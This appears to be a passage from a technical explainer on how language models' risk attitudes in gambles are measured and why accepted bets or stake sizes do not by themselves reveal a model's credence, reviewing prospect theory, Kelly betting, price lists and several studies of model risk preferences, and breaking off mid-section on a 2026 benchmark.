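# Risk Attitudes of Language Models in Gambles, and How to Separate Credence from Utility

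## Why an accepted bet does not reveal a probability

A language model's risk attitude is how it chooses when payoffs depend on chance, such as whether it takes a sure 50 points over a coin flip for 100, and how many points it gives up to avoid the flip. A model asked how likely something is will give a number, its reported probability, but nothing commits it to act on that number, and its choices may not match it. Because the same is true of people, economists and philosophers have used bets to measure beliefs at least since Frank Ramsey's essay on the subject appeared in 1931. But whether a bettor accepts a bet depends on both how likely they think the event is and how much they value the payoffs.

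Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, gave language models a bankroll of 1,000,000 fictional coins and had them bet on whether other models would answer mathematics questions correctly. One question was whether 9,835,109 is prime, and one of the models answering was a small one that the prompt described as suited to "lightweight tasks". The odds were even, so a correct prediction won the stake and a wrong one lost it. If a betting model put 10,000 coins on the small model getting the question right, a reader would naturally conclude that the betting model thought success more likely than not, because a bet at even odds gains coins on average only if the chance of winning is above one half. If the stake were 90,000 coins, the same reader would probably conclude that the betting model was nearly sure.

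Both conclusions depend on an unstated assumption about what the coins are worth to the model.

### Credence, utility and the value of a gamble

An agent's credence in a proposition is the degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the agent acts as if it has. The words "acts as if" make the term usable for a language model without a theory of what goes on inside it. A utility function gives how much each outcome is worth to the agent, which need not be proportional to the coins or dollars involved. The expected value of a gamble is its average payoff, each payoff weighted by its probability. Its expected utility is the same average taken over the utilities of the payoffs, which Neth (2019), in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, writes as

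EU = p(E₁)·u(o₁) + p(E₂)·u(o₂) + … + p(Eₙ)·u(oₙ),

where p(E) is the agent's credence in event E and u(o) is the utility of the outcome that follows if E happens.

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the agent finds as good as the gamble. It equals the expected value for a risk-neutral agent and is lower for a risk-averse one. In expected utility theory, risk aversion comes from a utility function that flattens as it rises, so the hundredth coin adds less utility than the first.

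Loss aversion is a separate trait: the agent weighs a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose, puts both traits into one value function. It measures payoffs as gains and losses from a reference point, usually the agent's present holdings. In the notation of Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen (2010), in *Risk and Time Preferences*, the function is

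v(x) = x^σ for a gain (x ≥ 0), and v(x) = −λ·(−x)^σ for a loss (x < 0).

The power σ sets the curvature, with σ = 1 giving a straight line, and the multiplier λ sets the extra weight on losses, with λ = 1 giving none. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, fitted the function to the choices of 25 graduate students and found a median power of 0.88 and a median λ of 2.25. Tanaka and colleagues ran their experiments in Vietnamese villages and found more curvature, with σ around 0.6, and an average λ of 2.63. (The full theory also has a probability weighting function, which lets a known chance count for more or less than its size. The examples below leave it out.)

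### How curvature and loss aversion distort a bet

Suppose an agent has credence 0.7 in some event and the utility function u(x) = x^0.5. It is offered a ticket that pays 100 coins if the event happens and nothing otherwise. The ticket's expected value is 70 coins, but its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is the utility of a certain 49 coins. The agent will therefore pay up to 49 coins for the ticket. An observer who assumes the agent is risk neutral divides 49 by 100 and infers a probability of 0.49, which we call the unadjusted betting probability. The observer wrongly concludes that the agent thinks the event slightly unlikely.

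In general, with prize X, credence p and power σ, the certainty equivalent C solves C^σ = p·X^σ, so C = p^(1/σ)·X. The unadjusted betting probability is then C/X = p^(1/σ).

| Credence | σ = 1 | σ = 0.88 | σ = 0.6 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

With the curvature estimated for Tversky and Kahneman's students, the error is modest. With stronger curvature it becomes large, and the relative error is largest for unlikely events. At σ = 0.5, for example, a credence of 0.10 looks like 0.01. This matters when measuring a model's credence in a rare outcome. If σ is above 1, the agent is risk seeking and its credence looks higher than it is.

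The prize X has dropped out of the formula, so an agent that values gains from a reference point by a power function distorts the value of a ticket for one coin by the same proportion as a ticket for a million. Keeping the stakes small therefore doesn't help with such an agent. It should help with an agent whose utility depends smoothly on its total wealth, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch.

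Loss aversion enters when the agent can lose something. Consider a bet that wins or loses the same stake s. The agent accepts if p·s^σ is greater than λ·(1 − p)·s^σ. The stake and the curvature cancel, and what remains is the condition

p > λ / (1 + λ).

At λ = 2.25, an agent accepts an even bet only if its credence is above 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69. At the Vietnamese villagers' average of 2.63, the threshold is about 0.72. An agent with a credence of 0.65 turns down the bet in both cases, even though it would make money on average, and an observer who assumes risk neutrality concludes that its credence is below 0.5. Tversky and Kahneman's students showed the same reluctance. They required a possible gain of about 61 dollars to accept an even chance of losing 25, and about 202 dollars to accept an even chance of losing 100.

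If λ is at least 1, an agent that accepts an even bet has a credence of at least one half, so the naive reading of the 10,000-coin bet is safe. A refusal reveals little, since it is consistent with any credence from 0 up to 0.69. The inference from acceptance, however, is safe only if the observer knows that the agent is not loss seeking. At λ = 0.5 the threshold drops to one third, and an accepted bet no longer shows that the agent thinks it will probably win.

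### Different beliefs, same choices

Suppose an agent will pay at most 49 coins for the ticket that pays 100. The agent may have a credence of 0.7 and a square-root utility function, or it may have a credence of 0.49 and a linear one. Tickets with other prizes on the same event would not distinguish these cases, because either agent would pay at most 49% of any prize. Economists call this a failure of identification because the data fit more than one combination of belief and preference, and more data of the same kind would not show which is correct.

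Neth gives a starker case. Alice and Bob both believe that a coin is fair, and each can buy a bet that pays one dollar on heads. Alice will pay 50 cents and Bob only 10. Treating these prices as credences gives the right answer for Alice but wrongly assigns Bob a credence of 0.1, because Bob's price depends on both belief and attitude to risk. The price also fits a power utility function with σ of about 0.3, but Neth stipulates that Bob values money linearly and puts all of the caution into a separate function that discounts uncertain prizes. An observer could therefore know exactly how much Bob values money and still get Bob's belief wrong.

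Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, by assuming a belief in order to infer a preference. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, uses the example of the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder either accepts the split or leaves both players with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence of a taste for fairness. Manski sets up six types of proposer by combining two utility functions (one selfish, one that cares equally about both players) with three sets of beliefs about which offers a responder will accept. Four of the six types offer exactly half, including two selfish types that do so because they expect a lower offer to be rejected too often. Manski concludes that economists should ask people for their probabilities and use the answers alongside their choices. This advice only partly applies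 to language models, because researchers often offer a model bets to find out whether its reported probabilities can be trusted.

*Compact Securities Markets for Pareto Optimal Reallocation of Risk* (Pennock and Wellman, 2013) states the ambiguity between credence and utility in its most general form. If an agent's credence in each possible state of the world is multiplied by a positive factor, which may differ from state to state, and its utilities in that state are divided by the same factor, the products do not change, so neither does the ranking of any two actions. Every pattern of choice therefore fits a continuous family of agents that an observer of actions alone cannot tell apart.

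This general result is harder to get around than the tie between the two ticket buyers, who differ in how they value sure amounts and known chances, so gambles of another kind would separate them. The altered agents in Pennock and Wellman's family agree on every choice, so observing more choices cannot separate them. Unlike ordinary bettors, they value a coin more in some states than in others. An observer can exclude them only by assuming that the value of a prize does not depend on which event occurs. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) points out that betting behavior identifies beliefs only under that assumption.

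A betting price reveals what Pennock and Wellman call the risk-neutral probability: the credence in each state multiplied by the worth of one extra coin in that state, rescaled so that the results add up to 1. This can be far from the credence itself. For example, an agent with logarithmic utility might have a credence of 0.5 in an event, with earlier bets that will leave it with 200 coins if the event happens and 100 if it does not. An extra coin is worth half as much to the agent when it has 200 as when it has 100, so its price for a further small bet on the event is one third of the prize rather than half. The gap arises because the agent is averse to risk and already has money riding on the event. The same gap can arise in any study that lets a model place many related bets at once.

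### What the size of a stake shows

So far the agent has only said yes or no, or named a price. Letting it choose its own stake looks more informative, and the mathematics of stakes goes back to Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*. Kelly considered a gambler who can reinvest winnings. Betting everything on each favorable round maximizes the expected value of the gambler's capital, and betting a certain fraction maximizes the expected logarithm of it. For even odds, Ferguson, in *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games*, derives the fraction by maximizing

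p·log(1 + f) + (1 − p)·log(1 − f),

which gives f = 2p − 1 when p is above one half, and no bet otherwise.

At even odds and a credence of 0.75, the agent with logarithmic utility stakes half of its funds. A risk-neutral agent with the same credence stakes all of them, since every additional coin wagered adds to the expected payoff. An agent whose utility is the square root of its total funds stakes 80%. A stake of half the funds therefore implies a credence of 0.75 if the bettor has logarithmic utility, but about 0.63 if it has square-root utility. A risk-neutral bettor stakes half only when it is indifferent, and when it stakes everything, the observer learns only that its credence is above 0.5. The agent with prospect theory's value function stakes everything if its credence is above 0.69 and nothing if it is below.

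It would be a mistake to infer credences by assuming that one of these rules is the rational one. Ferguson describes a gamble with a two-thirds chance of doubling the stake, repeated for 20 days. Betting everything each day multiplies the starting fortune by about 315 on average, but ends in ruin with a probability of 99.97%. Most people would call that foolish. Yet Kelly conceded that when the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler compares being broke with being rich. He also conceded that a gambler who cannot reinvest should maximize the expected payoff.

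### The fictional-coin study

Todasco's experiment shows how informative stakes can be and the limits of that information. Six models answered 100 mathematics and logic questions. Three others, Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking, predicted which answers would be right. In one condition they only made predictions, and in the other they also staked between 1 and 100,000 coins on each prediction. They bet in four rounds of 150, and the total staked in a round could not exceed the current bankroll. Each predicting model did three runs per condition, which gave 5,400 bets.

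The coins did little for accuracy, which was 81.5% with betting and 79.1% without, a difference that chance could explain. The stakes, though, tracked accuracy closely:

| Stake in coins | Bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

Only 2 of the 170 largest bets lost. Todasco seems right that the size of a bet indicates confidence in a way that a yes or no alone does not.

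The signal can rank predictions because, within a round, every bet had the same odds and drew on the same bankroll. A bettor who wants more coins, whether cautious or bold, has reason to stake at least as many on the likelier of two predictions. The order of its stakes should therefore roughly follow the order of its credences, and an observer doesn't need to know its utility function to infer that order.

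The size of a stake does not reveal the level of confidence behind it. The 98.8% figure came from the answer key, and an observer could not have inferred it from a stake of 40,000 coins. Under Kelly's rule for a single bet, staking 40,000 coins from a bankroll of 1,000,000 implies a credence of 0.52, and staking 1,000 implies 0.5005. These values are far from the results, partly because the rule covers one bet at a time and the models had to spread their coins over 150. A risk-neutral bettor in the first round would have staked the maximum of 100,000 on about ten predictions and almost nothing on the rest, however sure it was of the eleventh. The clearest example is a Qwen run in which the model staked a single coin on every question in the first round. That looks like a complete lack of confidence, but 70% of its predictions in that round were correct.

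Even the ranking should be read with some caution when bets from different rounds and models are pooled. The average bankroll grew from 1 million coins to 4.3 million by the start of the last round, so a stake of 40,000 fell from 4% of a model's funds to about 1%. Accuracy rose from 75% to 87% over the same rounds, as the models learned which of the others to trust. Large stakes may therefore be linked to correct predictions partly because the models had more coins in later rounds, when they also knew more. Comparing bets within each round would show how much of the link this explains.

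When the odds differ from bet to bet, larger stakes need not mean higher credences. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four models state probabilities for each of the tournament's 104 matches and stake up to 100 virtual dollars at bookmakers' odds. The correlation between stake and stated confidence was 0.85 for Grok, a little over 0.5 for Gemini and ChatGPT, and −0.20 for Claude, which tended to stake more on outcomes it thought less likely. A rational bettor can show the same pattern, because its stakes depend on the gap between its own probability and the bookmaker's. (Claude's bets against the market lost money, so it judged these gaps poorly.) For example, a bettor with logarithmic utility should stake an eighth of its funds on an outsider that it gives a 30% chance at odds of 4 to 1, but only 4% on a favorite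 that it gives a 68% chance at odds of 1 to 2. An observer who took the larger stake as a sign of greater confidence would conclude that the bettor thought the outsider more likely to win.

### Why models make the problem harder

Researchers who study people face the same confound, but they have the advantage that everyone in their experiments has a use for money. Tversky and Kahneman paid their students a flat 25 dollars and did not pay out on the gambles, because in their experience people chose in much the same way when their pay depended on their choices. Students know how to value 100 dollars even when it is hypothetical.

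A language model receives no payment for its bets, and there is no settled reason to think that money or points matter to it. Todasco acknowledges having done very little to convince the models that the coins mattered. The prompt told each model that it was an expert gambler hoping to earn a lot of coins. The resulting stakes might express a stable valuation of coins, or they might only imitate how an expert gambler bets, in which case a different role could change the stakes without changing the model's credence. If the coins are worth nothing to the model, its utility function is flat, and every bet has the same expected utility whatever the credence. The single-coin stakes might then reflect neither caution nor doubt.

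## Measuring a model's risk attitude with gambles of known chance

When a prompt states the chance of winning, a model's beliefs affect its choice much less. A model that takes a sure 40 points over a 50% chance of 100 presumably still believes that the chance is 50%. The gap between the gamble's average payoff and the sure amount the model accepts instead should therefore reflect how it values points and risk. An observer needs to know this before inferring the model's credence from any other bet. Such gambles also test whether the model cares about points, since a model that doesn't has no reason to choose 100 of them over 50.

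### From a list of choices to an estimate

The researcher picks a gamble, such as a 50% chance of 100 points and otherwise nothing, and writes a price list, which is a series of choices between that gamble and a sure amount that rises from row to row (for instance 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95). An agent that wants points should take the gamble in the early rows and the sure amount in the later ones. Because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, the researcher asks each row many times, using a fresh context each time so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. The switching point is the sure amount that the model takes in half of the runs. With 100 runs per row, the standard error on each row's rate is at most five percentage points.

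Suppose a model takes the gamble over a sure 35, but takes a sure 45 over the gamble. Its certainty equivalent lies between the two, and researchers usually take the midpoint, 40. With the power function from the previous section and no probability weighting,

40^σ = 0.5 × 100^σ, so σ = ln 0.5 / ln 0.4 ≈ 0.76.

The choices only show that σ is between 0.66 (if the certainty equivalent is 35) and 0.87 (if it is 45). That range matters for rare events, because a credence of 0.10 would produce an unadjusted betting probability of 0.03 if σ is 0.66 and 0.07 if σ is 0.87. The estimate also assumes that the model weights outcomes by their stated chances. If the model gave an even chance a weight of only 0.42, the same certainty equivalent would imply a σ of about 0.95, which would make its utility function nearly linear.

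Measuring loss aversion requires a gamble with a possible loss. Suppose a model accepts an even chance of losing 100 only when the possible gain is at least 150. If value is linear, 0.5 × 150 = λ × 0.5 × 100, so λ = 1.5. If σ is 0.76 for both gains and losses, λ = 1.5^0.76, or about 1.36. The researcher therefore has to estimate the curvature, σ, first, and any error in σ carries over into λ.

With one gamble per parameter, the equations nearly always have a solution, so solving them doesn't test whether a power function describes the model. Researchers therefore usually present dozens of gambles and find the parameters that best fit all the switching points together. The best check is whether the fitted curve predicts choices left out of the fit better than expected value does.

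### What different lists can identify

The best-known list varies the chances and keeps the payoffs fixed. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave 212 people ten choices between two gambles. Option A paid $2.00 or $1.60, and option B paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payoff was the same for both options and rose from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person picks A four times and then switches to B. Five safe choices imply a σ between 0.59 and 0.85, and six imply one between 0.32 and 0.59. Holt and Laury report 1 − σ, so their higher numbers mean more risk aversion. The last row offers a certain $3.85 against a certain $2.00, so it checks whether the subject understands the task and wants the money.

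About two thirds of the subjects made more than four safe choices. In the first round, 28 of the 212 subjects switched from B back to A at least once, which no single value of σ can explain. Holt and Laury kept these subjects in the data and counted their safe choices.

The list yields one number, and factors other than the curvature of the utility function can change it. For example, someone who underweights a 60% chance will also stay with option A for longer. *Measuring Risk Aversion Model Independently* compared the list with a method that does not rely on a specific utility function, and found that the two methods ranked people quite differently.

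Tanaka and colleagues designed three series of paired gambles to estimate curvature, probability weighting and loss aversion separately. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, adapted them for language models with these payoffs in dollars:

| Series | Option A | Option B | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% chance of 20, otherwise 5 | 10% chance of X, otherwise 2 | 14, with X rising from 34 to 850 |
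| 2 | 90% chance of 20, otherwise 15 | 70% chance of X, otherwise 2 | 14, with X rising from 27 to 65 |
| 3 | Even chance of a small gain or a small loss | Even chance of winning 15 or losing 5 to 10 | 7, with B becoming more attractive |

The weighting function in this design is w(p) = exp[−(−ln p)^α]. At α = 1, every chance counts as its actual value. A 10% chance counts as about 17% at α = 0.69 and about 7% at α = 1.18.

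Series 1 and 2 together identify σ and α, because curvature delays the switch to B in both series, whereas overweighting small chances brings it forward in Series 1 and delays it in Series 2. For example, an agent with linear value and α = 0.69 and an agent with σ = 0.7 and no probability weighting both switch to B at row 4 of Series 2, but in Series 1 the first switches at row 5 and the second at row 10. Series 3 then identifies λ, given the σ from the first two series.

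### Rabin's argument about small stakes

The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that explaining people's caution over small stakes by a curved utility function of total wealth has absurd consequences. This is a reason to doubt the same explanation for a model's caution over a few points. Suppose an agent maximizes expected utility over its total wealth, never values an extra dollar more as it gets richer, and turns down an even chance of losing 10 dollars or gaining 11, however much it has. Then the 11 dollars above its current wealth are together worth no more to it than the 10 dollars below. The dollar just above this 21-dollar range must therefore be worth at most 10/11 as much as the dollar just below it.

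The refusal holds at every level of wealth, so the same drop repeats every 21 dollars. The value of further gains shrinks so fast that even an infinite gain is worth no more than 231 dollars at the current value of a dollar. As wealth falls, the value of a dollar rises by at least a tenth every 21 dollars, so losing 168 dollars lowers the agent's utility by about 240 in the same units. The agent would therefore refuse an even chance of losing 168 dollars or gaining any sum, which almost nobody is cautious enough to do.

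Holt and Laury found the same difficulty in their data. The utility function u(x) = −exp(−0.2x) predicts five safe choices at the original payoffs, close to the observed average of 5.2. When they multiplied the payoffs by 20 and paid in cash, the function predicted nine safe choices, but people made six on average. They needed a function with two parameters to fit the choices at both payoff levels.

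If a model turns down a bet that risks 10 points to gain 11, curvature in its utility over total points is a poor explanation, and researchers should not use a curve fitted to such bets to predict its choices over thousands of points. Loss aversion measured from a reference point is a more plausible explanation. An agent with linear value and a loss-aversion coefficient of λ = 1.2 refuses that bet but accepts one that risks 1,000 points to gain 1,300. The refusal may also be noise, but if it is loss aversion, making the bets smaller will not make the model risk neutral.

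Changing the stakes is a natural way to tell these explanations apart, but a language model's payoffs are normally hypothetical. Holt and Laury's subjects made 6.0, 6.8 and 7.2 safe choices on average when real payoffs were 20, 50 and 90 times the original. When the same large payoffs were hypothetical, they made 4.9, 5.1 and 5.3, about as many as at the original stakes. If a model's choices do not change with the stakes, the reason may be that it has a power utility function, or only that nothing is at stake.

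### The first studies of language models

Between 2022 and early 2025, several groups gave these tasks to language models. Newer models have replaced all the models they tested, so the estimates are mainly of historical interest, but the designs and their problems are still relevant.

*Can Language Representation Models Think in Bets?* (Tang and Kejriwal, 2022) tested whether models could recognize a good bet. It used four small models of the BERT type, which score candidate answers instead of writing text. A typical question described a coin flip that won a diamond on heads and lost a pen on tails, and asked what to do "to maximize my expected gains", with three possible answers. No model got more than 53% right without training on bets. After training, accuracy was nearly perfect on the same kind of bet, but fell by about a quarter when a die or a deck of cards replaced the coin. Because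 the question asked for the highest expected gain, a wrong answer shows a lack of competence and is not evidence about risk attitude.

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 more than 13,000 choices between gambles. Only the largest of the four versions did better than chance, and it did worse than people. They also ran 17 problems modeled on Kahneman and Tversky's, and read the probability of each option directly from the model instead of estimating it from repeated answers. GPT-3 showed three of the six biases they looked for, including a framing effect, in which its choices differed between two problems with the same final amounts. In the first, it started with 1,000 dollars and chose between an even chance of 1,000 more and a sure 500 more. It chose the gamble with probability 0.52. In the second, it started with 2,000 dollars and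 chose between an even chance of losing 1,000 and a sure loss of 500. The probability of choosing the gamble rose to 0.62. Binz and Schulz did not fit a utility function.

*LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) tested nine models on 56 gambles, each with seven sure amounts to accept or reject, and sampled each prompt 100 times. It estimated a model's risk attitude only if at least 80% of the model's answers showed a single switching point between accepting and rejecting. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed. For gains, both weighted chances at about their actual size and were less risk averse than the students in Tversky and Kahneman's study. For losses, GPT-4 was risk averse, while GPT-4 Turbo was risk seeking and distorted chances more than people do.

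Jia and colleagues gave the three series to GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro, with 300 repetitions per model. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) gave Ross and colleagues' lists to two small open models, which they asked to role-play 400 invented people. The table converts Jia and colleagues' curvature figures, which are 1 − σ, to the σ used here, and gives Liu and colleagues' exponent for gains.

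| Model | Study | σ | α | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Jia and colleagues | 0.40 | 1.18 | 1.48 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Jia and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.76 | 6.32 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Jia and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.88 | 2.33 |
| Llama 3 8B | Liu and colleagues | 1.22 | – | 0.50 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Liu and colleagues | 1.01 | – | 1.03 |
| People, for comparison | Jia and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.69 | 3.47 |

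These results are inconsistent. Jia and colleagues conclude that language models are generally risk averse and loss averse, as people are, but Llama was neither, and OLMo was almost exactly risk neutral. Differences between models could explain this, but not the results for GPT-4 Turbo, which Jia and colleagues found more risk averse than people and Ross and colleagues found less risk averse. The two studies' prompts differed in at least two ways that might matter. Ross and colleagues stated the expected value of every gamble and asked for a reason after the choices, whereas Jia and colleagues gave no expected values and told the model not to explain.

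Results on role-play also conflict. When Jia and colleagues asked models to consider a person of a given age, sex and education, GPT-4 Turbo's σ rose from 0.40 to 0.74 and Claude's λ fell from 6.3 to 2.6. In Liu and colleagues' study, the persona made almost no difference to choices between gambles. When asked directly, Llama labeled 94.5% of the female personas risk averse and 24.5% of the male ones, but its σ was 1.219 when it played the women and 1.218 when it played the men.

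### How a fitted curve can mislead

Some of these numbers depend heavily on the prompts. Jia and colleagues asked for the last row in which the model would choose option A, rather than for a choice in each row, and required an answer from 1 to 13 in the first two series and from 1 to 6 in the third. Liu and colleagues likewise told their models to switch exactly once. Such instructions keep inconsistent choices from showing up in the answers. Gemini 1.0 Pro, for example, has a full set of parameters in the table above even though it failed Ross and colleagues' test for a single switching point.

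The limits on the answers also put limits on the estimates. In Series 3, an agent with Claude's σ that chooses A through row 6, the most cautious answer allowed, could have any λ between about 4.8 and 13.5. The midpoint is 9.2, which is also the highest value that Jia and colleagues report for Claude. Their lowest is 3.0, and with a standard deviation of 2.8, most of the 300 runs must have been near one end or the other. Claude's average λ of 6.3 therefore describes few of its answers, and it depends heavily on the arbitrary midpoint of a very wide interval. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini reached a limit too: the lowest σ for both, 0.145, is what the most cautious permitted answers in Series 1 and 2 produce. (At least one published figure must be a mistake. The standard deviation of Claude's α is 0.26, which is impossible for values that all lie between 0.56 and 0.81.)

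A low R², the share of the variation in certainty equivalents that the fitted function explains, is a clear sign that the parameters describe little of what the model did. A high R² is less reassuring than it looks. Ross and colleagues report 0.99 for GPT-4 and 0.92 for GPT-4 Turbo, but their gambles range from large losses to large gains, and almost any sensible curve will predict a higher certainty equivalent for a better gamble. One of Liu and colleagues' lists compares a gamble, with a 30% chance of $200 and $100 otherwise, against seven sure amounts. Without probability weighting, every σ from 0.44 to about 2.4 leads to a switch between the same two rows, $125.99 and $141.42, so this list barely constrains σ and the fit depends on other gambles to narrow it down.

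Stating the expected value in the prompt is another problem, because a model that simply accepts sure amounts above that figure will appear to have σ and λ close to 1. OLMo's estimates look like this, so they may show risk neutrality or only that the model can compare two numbers. Holt and Laury left expected payoffs out of their instructions, and it would be better for researchers who test language models to do the same.

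Noise can pass for risk aversion when researchers fit individual choices. A common method assumes that the probability of choosing an option rises with its utility advantage along a logistic curve. Imagine a risk-neutral but erratic model that takes an even chance of 1,000 points over a sure 400 in 70% of runs, and over a sure 600 in 30%. With σ = 1 the advantages are 100 units of utility in each direction, and the logistic curve then predicts practically no mistakes. If the researcher has not included a parameter for the scale of the noise, the program can only account for the mistakes by lowering σ until the differences in utility are small. In this example the best fit is σ = 0, the lowest possible value, for a model with no aversion to risk. Holt and Laury included a noise parameter for a related reason: without one, they could not have told whether people became more risk averse at high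 stakes or only more careful. (The section on choice noise and position bias describes these models in more detail.)

Even λ is not always comparable between studies. Ross et al. and Liu et al. allow different exponents for gains and losses, which makes λ depend on the unit of money. When Llama role-played men, its exponents were 1.218 for gains and 1.121 for losses, and its λ was 0.52. If the same choices were written in cents instead of dollars, λ would be 0.81.

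A model's training data may also include the test problems. Binz and Schulz warn that GPT-3's training data probably included famous experiments, and GPT-3 gave strange answers when they changed some of them slightly. In one problem, 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue. GPT-3 estimated the probability that a cab was blue reasonably well, but when they asked for the probability that it was black, it answered 20%. Ross and colleagues changed the wording of the original studies but concede that they cannot rule out memorized responses. New payoffs and unusual probabilities, such as a 37% chance of 830, make recall less likely, though a model can still imitate the general pattern of human answers.

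It therefore seems premature to conclude from these fits that GPT-4 Turbo "is risk averse" or that Claude "prefers" to avoid losses. A fitted σ summarizes how a model answered one kind of question. Running the same prompt 300 times makes that estimate more precise, but it is not like testing 300 people, and it does not show that the model would choose the same way under another prompt. The estimate becomes useful for correcting a bet when it also predicts the model's choices in that bet's format, with the same role, payoffs and instructions about explaining.

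## How current models choose in gambles

Studies published in 2026 agree with one another more than earlier studies did. When a prompt states the chances, most recent models that reason before answering come close to maximizing expected value and show little loss aversion. There are exceptions, including one leading model, so an observer cannot assume that an untested model is risk-neutral. It is also unclear whether models remain risk-neutral when they bet on events whose chances the prompt does not state, which are the bets that matter for measuring credence.

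### Reasoning models and conversational models

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same choices to 20 language models and 360 people. They used three pairs of gambles, similar to classic problems but with different numbers to make recall less likely:

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 and 32.64 |
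| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | A certain 3,500 | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

Each pair appeared once with amounts to win and once with the same amounts to lose. Ge and colleagues also varied the order of the options and the kind of explanation they asked for, and gave each model every version ten times. They then correlated each model's choice rates with the choices of an imaginary agent that always maximizes expected payoff. A correlation of 1 means the model's choices follow that agent's from version to version.

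The three reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) chose more like the expected-payoff maximizer than the four conversational models did. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and their correlations with the maximizer ranged from 0.86 to 1. The conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) all had correlations below 0.5. The correlation for people was only 0.14, probably because Ge and colleagues had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. None of the seven models chose much like the people. The closest was Claude Haiku 4.5, whose correlation with them was 0.42.

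The reasoning and conversational models also responded differently to framing. An agent that takes an 80% chance of winning 5,000 over a sure 3,500, because the gamble is worth more on average, should prefer a sure loss of 3,500 to an 80% chance of losing 5,000. The reasoning models usually made this switch. The conversational models often did not, and framing influenced them more than it did the human participants. Swapping the order of the options also changed the conversational models' choices but hardly affected the reasoning models.

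A correlation near 1 is only a loose test of risk neutrality. Without probability weighting, an agent with a power utility function makes the same choices as the expected-payoff maximizer in all three pairs if its σ is between about 0.73 and 1.24. A credence of 0.10 would produce an unadjusted betting probability of 0.04 at the low end of that range and 0.16 at the high end. The choices also do not closely constrain the prospect-theory parameters that Ge and colleagues fitted. They report a σ of 0.87 for GPT-5.1 and 1.33 for Olmo 3 32B Think, an open reasoning model, but both sets of parameters predict the expected-value choice in every pair, so the σ values do not show that GPT-5.1 is risk averse and Olmo risk seeking.

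### What makes the difference

Ge and colleagues attribute the split to training for mathematical reasoning. Their evidence comes from three open model families (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-30B and Olmo 3 7B), each with a conversational version and a version trained for mathematics or long reasoning. In every family, the reasoning version chose more like an expected-payoff maximizer. Its choices were also more predictable. When the chances were stated, predictions from the fitted parameters correlated with the choices at 0.99 or 1.00 for the reasoning versions and at 0.57 to 0.73 for the conversational ones.

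This is reasonable evidence that some part of reasoning training matters, but the paired versions differ in more than mathematics. The conversational Olmo model started from a checkpoint that had already been through the first stage of the reasoning version's training, so having that training was not enough. Whether the model reasons before it answers may matter at least as much. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that models chose more coherently, and closer to expected value, when they generated reasoning first.

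In Ge and colleagues' study, asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most conversational models closer to expected value, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid part of that gain. The prompt asked for the letter A or B "plus" an explanation, so some models may have chosen first and calculated afterwards.

Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated probabilities with histories of 20 or 100 past payoffs, so the model had to judge the options from those. All seven leading models moved away from expected value. The shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and very large for the conversational models. Most open reasoning models also shifted a lot. This matters especially for measuring credence, because a model betting on a real event must also estimate the probability itself.

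The size of the gap is hard to interpret, though, because each history is only a sample of an option's payoffs. In the first pair, the expected values differ by 0.36, and the average payoffs in two random histories would rank the options in the wrong order almost half the time, even with 100 payoffs in each. In those cases, a model that averages the payoffs it is shown would look irrational when judged against a benchmark that uses the underlying probabilities.

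### The shift toward neutrality

Measuring a model's certainty equivalent gives a sharper test. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, November 2026), by a team at the research organization Rethink Priorities, reports the broadest set of such measurements so far. The team asked models to choose between a sure amount, from 5 to 15 tokens, and a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a 50% chance of nothing. They put each of the eleven choices to each model 50 times.

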